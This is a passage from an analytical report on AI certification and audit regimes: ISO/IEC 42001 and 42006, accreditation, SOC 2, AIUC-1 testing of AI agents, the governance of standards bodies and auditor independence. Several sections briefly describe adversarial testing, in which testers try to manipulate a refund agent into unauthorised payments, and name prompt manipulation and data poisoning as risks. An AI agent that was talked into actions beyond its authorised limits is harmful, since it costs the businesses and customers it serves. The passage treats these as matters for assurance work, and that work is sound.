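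People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision, and another follows in the second year. Sigman describes these as shorter reviews that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. In the third year, the company needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

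Certificate dates can show whether recertification went smoothly. On IBM's information security certificate, the previous cycle expired on 29 November 2024 and the current one began on 6 December, although the recertification audit took place on 13 November. IBM apparently had no certificate in force for about a week. Such a short lapse is unlikely to mean much, but a six-month gap would deserve an explanation.

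Between audits, a certified company has to tell its certification body about changes that may affect its management system, such as new owners, new key staff or major changes to its processes. A new AI model built under the same processes may not need to be reported. A company could therefore replace its credit-scoring model in February, and the certification body might not look at how it handled the change until a surveillance audit in November.

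Outsiders usually learn little about what an audit found. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and IBM reported that Schellman completed its certification in under three months with no nonconformities. Either result could reflect excellent management or an undemanding audit, and readers cannot tell which without the audit report.

### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. These bodies must be impartial, competent and consistent, and they may not provide management system consultancy or internal audits to the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. For example, a certification body cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management systems, and it cannot outsource the audits.

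ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum experience for auditors. The checklist from NABCB gives these requirements for each one:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years in a full-time IT or data protection job, plus a minimum of one year working with AI
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years

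One year of experience is not much for judging the work of a company that trains large models. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning, bias, data quality and all the Annex A controls. The team must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. If the credit-scoring system had wrongly rejected hundreds of older applicants, the team should be able to work out whether the cause lay in data collection, testing or the approval of the release.

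A lead auditor normally needs experience from audits supervised by someone who has led or conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that experience when ISO published the rule, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can replace the required AI audits. Until about the end of 2027, a lead auditor may therefore know far more about information security than about AI.

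Certification bodies must also calculate audit time by a set method. In the final draft of the standard, ISO (2025) based the calculation on the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes, then adjusted it for other factors. This makes it harder for a certification body to win clients by offering a two-day audit of a large company. But headcount is a rough guide to how much auditors need to examine. A team of 15 can build a system that scores millions of borrowers, while 300 people may maintain a simple chatbot, so the adjustments would have to account for such differences.

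### The accreditation chain

Accreditation bodies check certification bodies against these rules. In the NABCB process, a certification body lists which of its procedures meets each requirement, and assessors mark whether it complies. An accreditation body also watches the certification body's auditors at work in a witness audit, and repeats the accreditation process every year, according to Sigman.

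These checks matter because anyone can issue a certificate. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was out, which confused buyers about what accredited certification meant.

Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another through regional groups, and a global organisation coordinates recognition of their work. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this role from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). It runs a single arrangement under which members recognise one another's accreditations. UKAS, the UK accreditation body, summarises the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" (*Celebrating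 the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). A hospital in Manchester can therefore treat a certificate issued under US accreditation much like one issued under British accreditation.

For Anthropic's certificate, the chain looks like this:

| Who | Who checks them | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman | Its AI management system, against ISO/IEC 42001 | Yearly |
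| Schellman | ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), in the US | Its competence and impartiality, against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and now ISO/IEC 42006 | Yearly |
| ANAB | Other accreditation bodies | Whether it accredits properly | About every four years |

The four-year interval comes from *International recognition*, a page by IAAC, the accreditation group for the Americas. The chain makes it much harder for an incompetent certifier to stay in business unnoticed. But each body mainly checks whether the one below follows its procedures, so the extra layers don't add closer scrutiny of the AI system. The early certificates were also issued under fewer rules than later ones. AWS and Anthropic announced theirs before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, so the auditors did not yet have to meet its experience requirements.

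ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for the number of certificates, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards in *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic from the certification body GlobalSTD. The infographic lists 1,474,118 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The ISO 9001 total was 837,978 a year earlier, and the 76% rise probably reflects better reporting more than new certificates.

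The number of accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 has grown. In 2024, Schellman became the first that ANAB accredited. The Dutch accreditation body recognised BSI, the British standards company, in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). ANAB accredited the German testing company DEKRA through its US business in November 2025 (DEKRA, 2025), and the accounting firm Aprio had also been accredited by July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026).

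### Good processes and bad systems

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that certification does not cover how any AI system behaves. Suppose two companies sell credit-scoring systems. One refuses to release a model if the approval gap between age groups exceeds 5 percentage points, and the other allows a gap of up to 15. Both write down their limits, test every release, record the results and have a manager accept the remaining risk. Both could be certified, and a bank comparing their certificates would see the same standard on each.

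Every certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A note in the certification standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 says that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, so a certified company may still be breaking discrimination law.

However, the audit does take some account of behaviour. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the organisation has achieved its objectives for that system. If the first maker's objectives include the 5-point limit and its latest model shows a gap of 8, the auditor should notice. The second maker's model could show a gap of 12 and still comfortably meet its objective. The audit therefore puts less pressure on an organisation that sets vague or easy objectives, much as a risk management framework with no auditor would.

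Supporters can reply that AI systems change too quickly for a single test to mean much. One reason ISO gives for the standard is that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use. A company that reliably tests each version, investigates complaints and withdraws faulty models may protect applicants better than one that passed a demanding test two years ago.

That argument is strong when the company's own tests are good and its limits are strict, but the certificate doesn't show that either is true. The argument also supports frequent checking, while certification auditors may visit only once a year and look at samples. A bank worried about older applicants would learn more if, besides the certificate, it had the maker's statement of applicability, its limit for the age gap and an independent test of the current version. ISO anticipated such combinations, and a scheme for certifying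 AI products can use a management system certificate as part of its evidence so that auditors don't have to repeat the work.

### Evidence from older standards

Researchers can study whether certification improves what companies do by looking at older management system standards. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is a close comparison because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for management but doesn't limit results, in this case pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and compliance.

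Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California, some of which adopted ISO 9001. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The benefits were clearest for the business itself, so the findings offer little reassurance to loan applicants, who need a company to reduce harm to people outside it.

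Both studies were observational. Companies choose whether to seek certification, and well-run ones may be more likely to do so. Matching and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The environmental result is still evidence that a process standard can have practical effects without setting performance limits. However, the certified facilities also faced legal limits on air pollution and had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so managers had reasons to make the process work, and researchers had figures to check. Many companies that certify their AI management systems publish no comparable figure for the harm their AI systems cause.

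## The organisations that write the standards

An auditor who assesses the maker of a credit-scoring system against ISO/IEC 42001 can't fail the company if the system approves too few older applicants, because the standard lets each company set that limit. A bank that relies on the certificate therefore also relies on ISO and IEC's decisions about what to require.

Some organisations write criteria to audit against, and others write rules for conducting audits. CASCO, an ISO committee, writes general rules for certification bodies. NIST writes frameworks and measurement methods, but it doesn't certify AI systems or the companies that make them.

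| Organisation | What it writes | Who takes part | Who approves a text | Who pays | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Criteria, guidance, rules for AI certifiers | National standards bodies and the experts they send | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, buyers of standards, experts' employers | No, apart from previews |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European criteria | European national standards bodies | National bodies, by weighted vote | As above, plus some EU money | Mostly no |
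| IEEE | Criteria for AI systems, technical standards | Engineers and companies | A ballot group, for its standards | Members, buyers, certification clients | CertifAIEd criteria and some related standards |
| ForHumanity | Criteria | Volunteers | ForHumanity, after open drafting | Donors and licensees | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| AIUC | Criteria for AI agents | A start-up and its consortium of security executives | AIUC | Investors and customers | Yes |
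| IAASB | Rules for assurance work | Appointed members from inside and outside accounting | The board, after public comment | Mainly the accounting profession | Yes |
| AICPA | Criteria and rules for US accountants | Accountants | Its committees, after public comment | Members, exam candidates, buyers of guides | Criteria and standards yes, detailed guides no |
| Institute of Internal Auditors, ISACA | Rules for internal and IT auditors | Auditors | Each association's own board | Members and exam candidates | Core standards |
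| ISO CASCO | Rules for certifiers | National standards bodies | National bodies, by vote | As for SC 42 | No, apart from previews |
| NIST | Frameworks, measurement methods | Government staff, with public input | The agency | US taxpayers | Yes |

### Authors of audit criteria

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and the IEC run for information technology. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and most of the other AI standards described so far. Its voting members are countries, and each has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A company can't join directly, but its employees can join their country's "mirror committee", which sends experts to the drafting groups.

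JTC 21 is the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. It adopts some international standards and writes others to support the EU AI Act. Larger countries' votes count for more. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), all ongoing projects are confidential, and anyone who wants details should contact their national standards body. The public can comment on each European standard at an enquiry before final adoption.

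IEEE, a professional association for engineers, admits individuals and companies to its drafting groups. An IEEE standard passes only if at least 75% of the ballot group return a vote and at least 75% of those voting yes or no approve it. IEEE developed the criteria for CertifAIEd, its certification for AI systems, in a separate ethics programme that it started in 2018. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

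ForHumanity is a non-profit organisation founded in 2016 that wants AI audits to work like financial audits. Anyone can join its drafting groups after accepting a code of conduct. Volunteers turn laws and ethical guidance into criteria that an auditor can mark as met or not met. ForHumanity trains individual auditors and licenses its criteria to firms, but does not carry out audits itself. It asks governments to recognise its certification schemes, since a company has little reason to pay for a certificate that no regulator or customer has asked for.

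Yes-or-no criteria make two auditors more likely to agree. An auditor can easily use one to confirm that the maker of the credit-scoring system has a committee to review bias, but it is much harder to write one for whether the committee's members know enough to spot a faulty fairness test.

The newest of these organisations is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the AIUC-1 standard. The US start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman's fund led the round and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested personally. AIUC wants to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, such as sending emails or making payments.

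### Authors of rules for auditors

The IAASB, which wrote ISAE 3000, has members from accounting firms and outside the profession. It publishes drafts for comment, and a separate oversight board checks that it follows its procedures. National bodies adopt its standards, often with local changes, as Australia did with ASAE 3000.

The AICPA, the professional body for US certified public accountants (CPAs), writes rules for examinations and criteria to use in them, and was revising both in 2026. Its Auditing Standards Board published the main draft of new examination rules on 26 February, with stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment. The board had not issued a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

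Accountants, too, want a larger part in writing AI criteria. According to NYSSCPA (2025), the accountants' society for New York State, a report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart concluded that CPAs should become "active players" in developing them. Accountants have long experience with evidence and independence, but they would also earn fees from the resulting audits.

The Institute of Internal Auditors writes standards for internal audits of any subject. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, has its own audit standards and certifies people. Its Advanced in AI Audit credential is open to those who already hold one of three established audit or accounting qualifications. It covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. The credential is evidence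 that a person knows about AI auditing, but it is not an assessment of any particular system.

CASCO, ISO's conformity assessment committee, wrote ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It also wrote ISO/IEC 17065, the equivalent for bodies that certify products. SC 42 then added the AI requirements in ISO/IEC 42006.

NIST influences audits indirectly, by providing measurements and terms that other organisations can use in their own requirements. It has tested face recognition algorithms for many years and publishes their error rates, but does not pass or fail them. An airport could use those figures to set its own limit on errors. AIUC-1 recommends that companies classify attacks on their agents and gives a NIST classification as an example to draw on.

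### ISO/IEC 42006 from proposal to publication

The standard for AI certifiers took about two and a half years to write. It entered the pre-draft stage on 27 January 2023 and the draft stage on 25 October 2023, and ISO published it in July 2025.

An ISO project starts with a proposal, usually from a national body or an existing committee. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree to begin, and several must also name an expert to work on it. The experts write a draft and the national bodies comment on it, often clause by clause. For this standard, British comments came through the committee ART/1. A member who thought one year of AI experience was too little for an auditor could have proposed three. If ART/1 agreed, the UK would have submitted the comment and the drafting group would have had to respond.

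The drafters look for consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. To pass, the draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. If the only voters were 30 participating countries, 22 approvals would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the eight objections would still block the draft. A final draft normally goes to a second vote on the same terms, with little room for technical changes.

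National and European bodies can then adopt the text under their own labels. This standard appears in the British listing as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42006", which is the British edition of the same international document.

AIUC works much faster because it needs no international vote. It updates AIUC-1 every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. Companies were deploying voice agents quickly, and an ISO committee could easily have taken two years to respond. The drawback is that two certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version each certificate covers.

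### What a SOC 2 examination covers

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, in which a CPA examines a company's controls over its information systems and gives an opinion on them. American companies routinely ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The examination considers controls related to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Security is always included, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

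In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the CPA gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. In a Type 2 report, the CPA also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company usually shares the report with customers under a confidentiality agreement. People call a company with such a report "SOC 2 certified" even if the CPA's opinion is qualified, and an unqualified report can still list controls that failed some tests.

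Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service agent that can refund card fees of up to $50 without approval. For a Type 2 report, the CPA might select 25 employees who left the supplier during the year and check that each lost access to customer records on time. This is useful evidence about a common weakness, but it doesn't show whether a persistent customer could talk the agent into refunding $500.

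The AICPA has proposed changes that would bring SOC 2 closer to such questions. Umesh reports that the draft criteria include points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (misleading an AI system through the text it receives), data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from), the management of training data and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed.

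The AI additions are "points of focus", the AICPA's guidance on how a company might meet a criterion. A company doesn't have to satisfy each one, so two suppliers could get clean reports under the new criteria after very different amounts of AI testing. O'Bannon (2026) reported in November, in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, that the AICPA is separately consulting on how companies should describe their systems in these reports. If a supplier's description never mentions the refund agent, a bank can't tell from the report whether the examination covered it.

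### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC set out the full requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The 51 requirements then in force covered data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. They included preventing one customer's data from reaching another, limiting what an agent can access, keeping logs of its actions and planning for harmful errors.

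One requirement concerns "tool calls", in which an agent uses another program for a task such as issuing a refund. AIUC gives an example much like the bank's. The supplier shows how it restricts the agent to approved tools and limits transactions, and what records it keeps. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its scope. The report lists the criteria, the findings, any fixes and retests, and the remaining risk. The bank decides whether that risk is acceptable, so the certificate informs its risk management but does not replace it.

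Several safeguards a bank might expect are optional under AIUC, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent. Human approval for sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control. The supplier could therefore certify an agent that refunds fees with no human involved. This may be sensible if refunds are limited to $50 but careless if the limit is $5,000, so the bank should ask which optional items the supplier chose.

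AIUC also words its controls unusually for an audit standard, dividing them into "shoulds" and "mays". Under ISO's drafting rules, "should" marks only a recommendation, but AIUC identifies the mandatory controls in a separate public registry. A reader who had only the list of requirements could easily underestimate how many are binding.

Outside auditors assess the supplier's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the company's role as the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Mindgard's guide, the auditor is also responsible for the adversarial testing, but AIUC says that is its own responsibility.

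### Quarterly retesting

AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, according to Mindgard. The standard requires third-party tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and tool calls. It also requires tests of resistance to attacks at least as often. An ISO/IEC 42001 certification auditor might visit only once a year and never try to make the AI fail.

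Testing every three months still leaves a gap, because the product can change in an afternoon. If AIUC tests the refund agent on 1 April and the supplier switches to a new language model on 8 April, customers could use the new version for 12 weeks before the next outside test. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring the supplier to document who approves major changes, including the choice of model, and to run its own tests before deploying them. The bank would still be relying on the supplier's own tests for those 12 weeks.

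The number of tests also limits what a good result can establish. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get an unauthorised refund and all of them fail. The success rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the usual 95% confidence level:

> Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If customers made 50 such attempts a day, a 1% success rate would produce an unauthorised refund about every two days. This also assumes the tester's attempts resemble the customers'. A customer who discovers a trick will repeat it and may post it online, so the real rate could be higher.

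The requirements for quarterly testing oblige the company to appoint qualified testers, define the scope, and document the results and repairs, but none sets a maximum failure rate. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, including how long the company has to fix the problem. The bank should therefore ask for the latest results. Zeltser, a security executive who has followed compliance certifications for years, recommends this in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

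### What the combined result says

The AICPA and AIUC describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Participating suppliers get a CPA's opinion on their controls and an AIUC certificate for their agent. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, calls this "a promising step toward more rigorous assessments" (2026, *Schellman CEO*). She adds that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

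The two results cover different questions about the refund agent:

| The bank's question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Do former employees of the supplier still have access to customer records? | The SOC 2 report |
| Did the supplier's controls work throughout the year? | A Type 2 SOC 2 report |
| Can a customer trick the agent into making an unauthorised refund? | AIUC-1 test results |
| Does the agent invent bank policies? | AIUC-1 test results |
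| Is $50 a sensible limit for refunds without human approval? | The bank's own risk assessment |
| Is the agent safe once connected to the bank's systems? | The bank's own tests, possibly with an outside assessor |

"Comprehensive" is therefore too strong if a reader takes it to include the bank's own use of the agent. AIUC is more careful in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it writes that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a financial institution has properly configured and controlled a specific use of AI. An agent that passed every test with a $50 limit might behave very differently after the bank gave it access to customers' savings accounts.

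Either result can also be out of date when the other is current. A supplier's SOC 2 period might end in December, while AIUC last tested its agent in March. A buyer who saw both logos on a website in May could assume that the two results covered the same systems at the same time.

### Certificates for a system and for an organisation

IEEE CertifAIEd and AIUC-1 are used to certify a particular system, while ISO/IEC 42001 is used to certify an organisation's management system. The US business of the accounting firm KPMG has both kinds of certificate. KPMG (2026) announced in August that AIUC had certified aIQ Capture, an agent-based platform KPMG developed, and that the firm had recently been certified to ISO 42001. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations and attempts to manipulate it, but the announcement omits how many it passed. If KPMG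 built another agent, the AIUC-1 certificate would not cover it, although the firm's management system might.

CertifAIEd uses a similar idea for a wider range of AI. Assessors trained under the IEEE programme examine a product or service against the criteria that suit its risks. The maker of the credit-scoring system could use the bias and transparency criteria to show how it tests approval rates and explains a refusal. AIUC-1 would fit that system badly, because it calculates scores and doesn't act on them. For the refund agent, the position is roughly reversed. CertifAIEd could show whether the supplier tells customers that they are talking to an AI, while AIUC-1 has much more detail on stopping unauthorised payments. (IEEE also uses the CertifAIEd name for a qualification for individuals, so a buyer should check whether a system or a person has been certified.)

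A certificate for a system is more specific, but a buyer has to define the system precisely. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which to submit. He recommends checking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. In a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC did define an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Even with that definition, a supplier could certify its safest agent and sell the buyer a different one.

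He also suggests examining the evidence for the safety and society requirements, because he thinks documentation alone can satisfy them. This is true of the two society requirements, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, which let a company "implement or document" safeguards. But the safety requirements include three kinds of quarterly outside testing.

Certificates for organisations stay relevant longer than certificates for AI systems, because a company that changes its model every month can keep the same process for testing and approving releases. A buyer can use both, and the work needed to earn them overlaps. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says companies already certified to ISO 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1, especially in governance and data security.

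### Who should write the standards

Committees that write AI standards often have to settle questions of value. Suppose a committee is drafting criteria for credit-scoring systems. If it limits the approval gap between age groups to 5 percentage points, some makers will have to retrain their models, and some banks may lend less accurately. If it allows 15 points, more older applicants will be refused loans they would have repaid. Statistical expertise can help estimate these effects, but it can't determine how to weigh them. If the committee sets no limit, the companies being audited will decide what gap is acceptable.

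Critics object that the people affected by algorithmic systems rarely help write the standards. Anyone may be able to apply to a mirror committee, but few can spare the time. If an expert paid $800 a day worked on a standard for four days a month over 30 months, those 120 days would cost $96,000. A large software company can afford that, but a charity for older borrowers probably can't. Companies can influence the result without acting in bad faith. If most experts at a meeting build AI systems, they will notice at once that a clause is expensive to implement, but may never learn that it fails people who can't use an online complaints form.

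European bodies have tried to correct this imbalance. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter ETUC hosts. EU law requires the bodies to encourage participation by consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. These organisations can comment on drafts but have no vote. Confidentiality makes their work harder, because a union can't publish a troubling clause and ask its members what they think.

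Access often remains restricted after publication because ISO sells most of its standards, typically for one or two hundred Swiss francs each. A rejected loan applicant who wanted to know what a certificate meant would have to buy the standard and perhaps several others it refers to. In 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission should have released four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because of an overriding public interest in access. ISO uses sales to pay for its work, so free access would need money from elsewhere. If large AI companies provided it, their influence might grow.

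Supporters of technical committees also have strong arguments. A legislature that wrote "credit scores shall be fair" would give auditors nothing they could check. Engineers know which tests are feasible, and a company that has tried to measure bias can warn a committee that a proposed method fails for small groups. Drafters also have to answer objections to reach consensus. An international standard saves a Danish company from commissioning a different audit in each of 30 countries, and it gives a country with few AI specialists criteria that it would struggle to write alone.

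Consensus can also weaken a standard, since drafters can end an argument by choosing a vaguer word. The forensic standard ASB 018 was written under rules on openness and balance, but Jin and colleagues found that laboratories could comply with it while missing its purpose. Standards work remains political under government control. NIST's AI framework is free and went through public consultation, but in 2025 the White House could still order the agency to remove whole topics from it.

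It would be sensible for elected bodies or regulators to set limits that trade one group's interests against another's, and for technical committees to work out how to measure compliance. For the credit-scoring system, a regulator could choose the 5-point limit and a committee could specify the test data and the sample size. The committee would still make value judgements when it defined what to measure. In the staffing company's case, leaving out applicants who gave up partway was enough to turn a failed audit into a pass. Affected people therefore need a say in the definitions too, and public money for their experts would probably help more than an open invitation to meetings.

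### An insurer's interest in its own standard

AIUC has more concentrated control than any company on an ISO committee. Zeltser notes that it writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to buy such a policy, which covers the actions of agents its customers deploy. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

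AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. An ordinary certifier loses little money when a certified product fails, whereas an insurer pays claims and can learn from them which safeguards work. Insurers have backed safety testing before. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, in its early years, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. Because the institute's income comes from insurers and not carmakers, it has less reason to please the carmakers it rates.

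How well the argument applies to AIUC depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Citing media reports, Mindgard writes that AIUC isn't a licensed insurance carrier. It designs the policies and sets prices, while partners, reportedly including the insurer Beazley, issue the policies and pay claims. AIUC earns a commission, and perhaps a bonus when claims are low.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. The supplier offers $60,000 for certification and would then pay $200,000 for insurance. AIUC would keep $30,000 of the premium as commission and receive another $20,000 if there were no large claim.

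| | AIUC pays claims itself | A partner pays claims |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurance income | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected bonus | None | $18,000 |
| Expected claims | −$500,000 | None |
| Expected result for AIUC | −$240,000 | $108,000 |

If AIUC paid the claims, it would refuse to certify the agent or demand repairs. With a partner paying them, AIUC would make money in the short term by issuing the certificate. The partner would probably notice the losses and could raise prices or end the arrangement, which would threaten AIUC's business. That threat constrains AIUC, but only after several bad years or one very large claim, and only for agents whose makers buy the insurance.

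Insurance also gives AIUC more reason to worry about harms that lead to claims. An unauthorised $500,000 payment leads to a claim, but if an agent is slightly less helpful to customers with a foreign accent, few of them will ever find out, and the insurer may pay nothing. A standard shaped mainly by claims could become excellent at preventing unauthorised payments but do little to prevent bias. The AIUC-1 requirements on harmful outputs do include bias, but an insurer would have little financial reason to tighten that part.

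The consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 doesn't fully correct for this. According to KPMG, it consists of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Their companies buy and use agents, so they have good reasons to want strong security tests. Neither bank customers nor workers who supervise agents have a comparable role. KPMG itself joined the consortium when it announced its certificate, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG would therefore help shape the standard behind its own certificate, and might later do assurance work connected with it.

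Insurers are a recognised interest group in other American standards work. For a standard covering staff who handle public safety data, a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists insurance as one of nine interest categories, alongside labour, consumers, manufacturers and enforcing authorities. An insurer can argue for a stricter clause, but the other eight groups can argue against it. At AIUC, by contrast, the company that publishes the final text also has the insurance business.

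AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also publishes its requirements and a history of changes, so anyone can criticise them without paying, unlike ISO's standards. But a bank can't use the published text to check how AIUC ran a particular test or why it accepted the result. AIUC could reduce its conflict of interest by letting an outside body accredit its auditors and letting other laboratories run the quarterly tests. It would then have less control over testing quality, and clients could look for a more lenient laboratory.

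## Auditors' independence, pay and supervision

Most auditors have a milder version of AIUC's conflict of interest, because they depend on fees from the companies they examine. Suppose the maker of a credit-scoring system pays an auditor $80,000 a year, and the auditor finds that the approval gap between age groups is 7.5 percentage points, above the agreed limit of 5. If the auditor reports this, the maker may well hire someone else next year.

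A bank that relies on the audit therefore needs to know how often this auditor would pass a bad system. Suppose 80% of credit-scoring systems meet the limit. Every maker claims that its own system does, so the bank learns nothing from the claim. A strict auditor passes 95% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that a system with this auditor's pass is good is:

> (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

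If 80% of systems are good, a pass from a lenient auditor who passes 95% of the good systems and 70% of the bad ones raises the chance that a system is good only to 84%. The auditor's report might look identical to one from a stricter auditor who passes the same share of good systems.

### Independence, competence and freedom to publish

An auditor can be independent of the client but not competent. A statistician with no ties to the maker might not think to ask the lender how many applications it sent, and so miss the 400 that an engineer dropped. A firm that helped design the maker's tests would know where to look, but it would be criticising its own work. If the contract lets the maker decide whether to publish, the bank may see even a skilled and independent auditor's report only if it is favourable.

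Bogen (2025) distinguishes checks by a "reasonably disinterested" verifier from inquiry with no limits on its scope or findings. Such a verifier is enough to confirm that a system's maker calculated its approval rates correctly. Finding a harm that the contract doesn't list requires unrestricted inquiry, which few companies will pay for.

Desai argues that independence matters most when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope. Under the White House accord, AI companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies or what independence requires.

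Competent auditors are also scarce. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on the state's AI safety law, Bramwell (2026) describes the required auditors as "a profession that does not exist". Desai adds that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

Developers can put pressure on auditors they don't pay, because they control access to their models. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The loss would be more serious for an organisation whose only work is testing unreleased models.

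### The usual safeguards

Other professions have developed rules to limit these pressures. The table applies the most common ones to the auditor of the credit-scoring system.

| Safeguard | What it would mean here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No auditing of one's own design work | A firm that designed the age test can't audit it | The firm may favour a method it has sold to other clients |
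| Limits on other services | The firm can't sell the maker consultancy | The firm still wants to keep the audit fee |
| Disclosure of fees | The report states what the maker paid, and for what | Readers must judge how much is too much |
| Cooling-off period | The lead auditor can't take a job with the maker for a year | A patient auditor can wait |
| Rotation | A new lead auditor takes over every five years | The new auditor has to learn the system |
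| Liability | The bank can sue over careless work | Carelessness is hard to prove, and contracts may cap damages |

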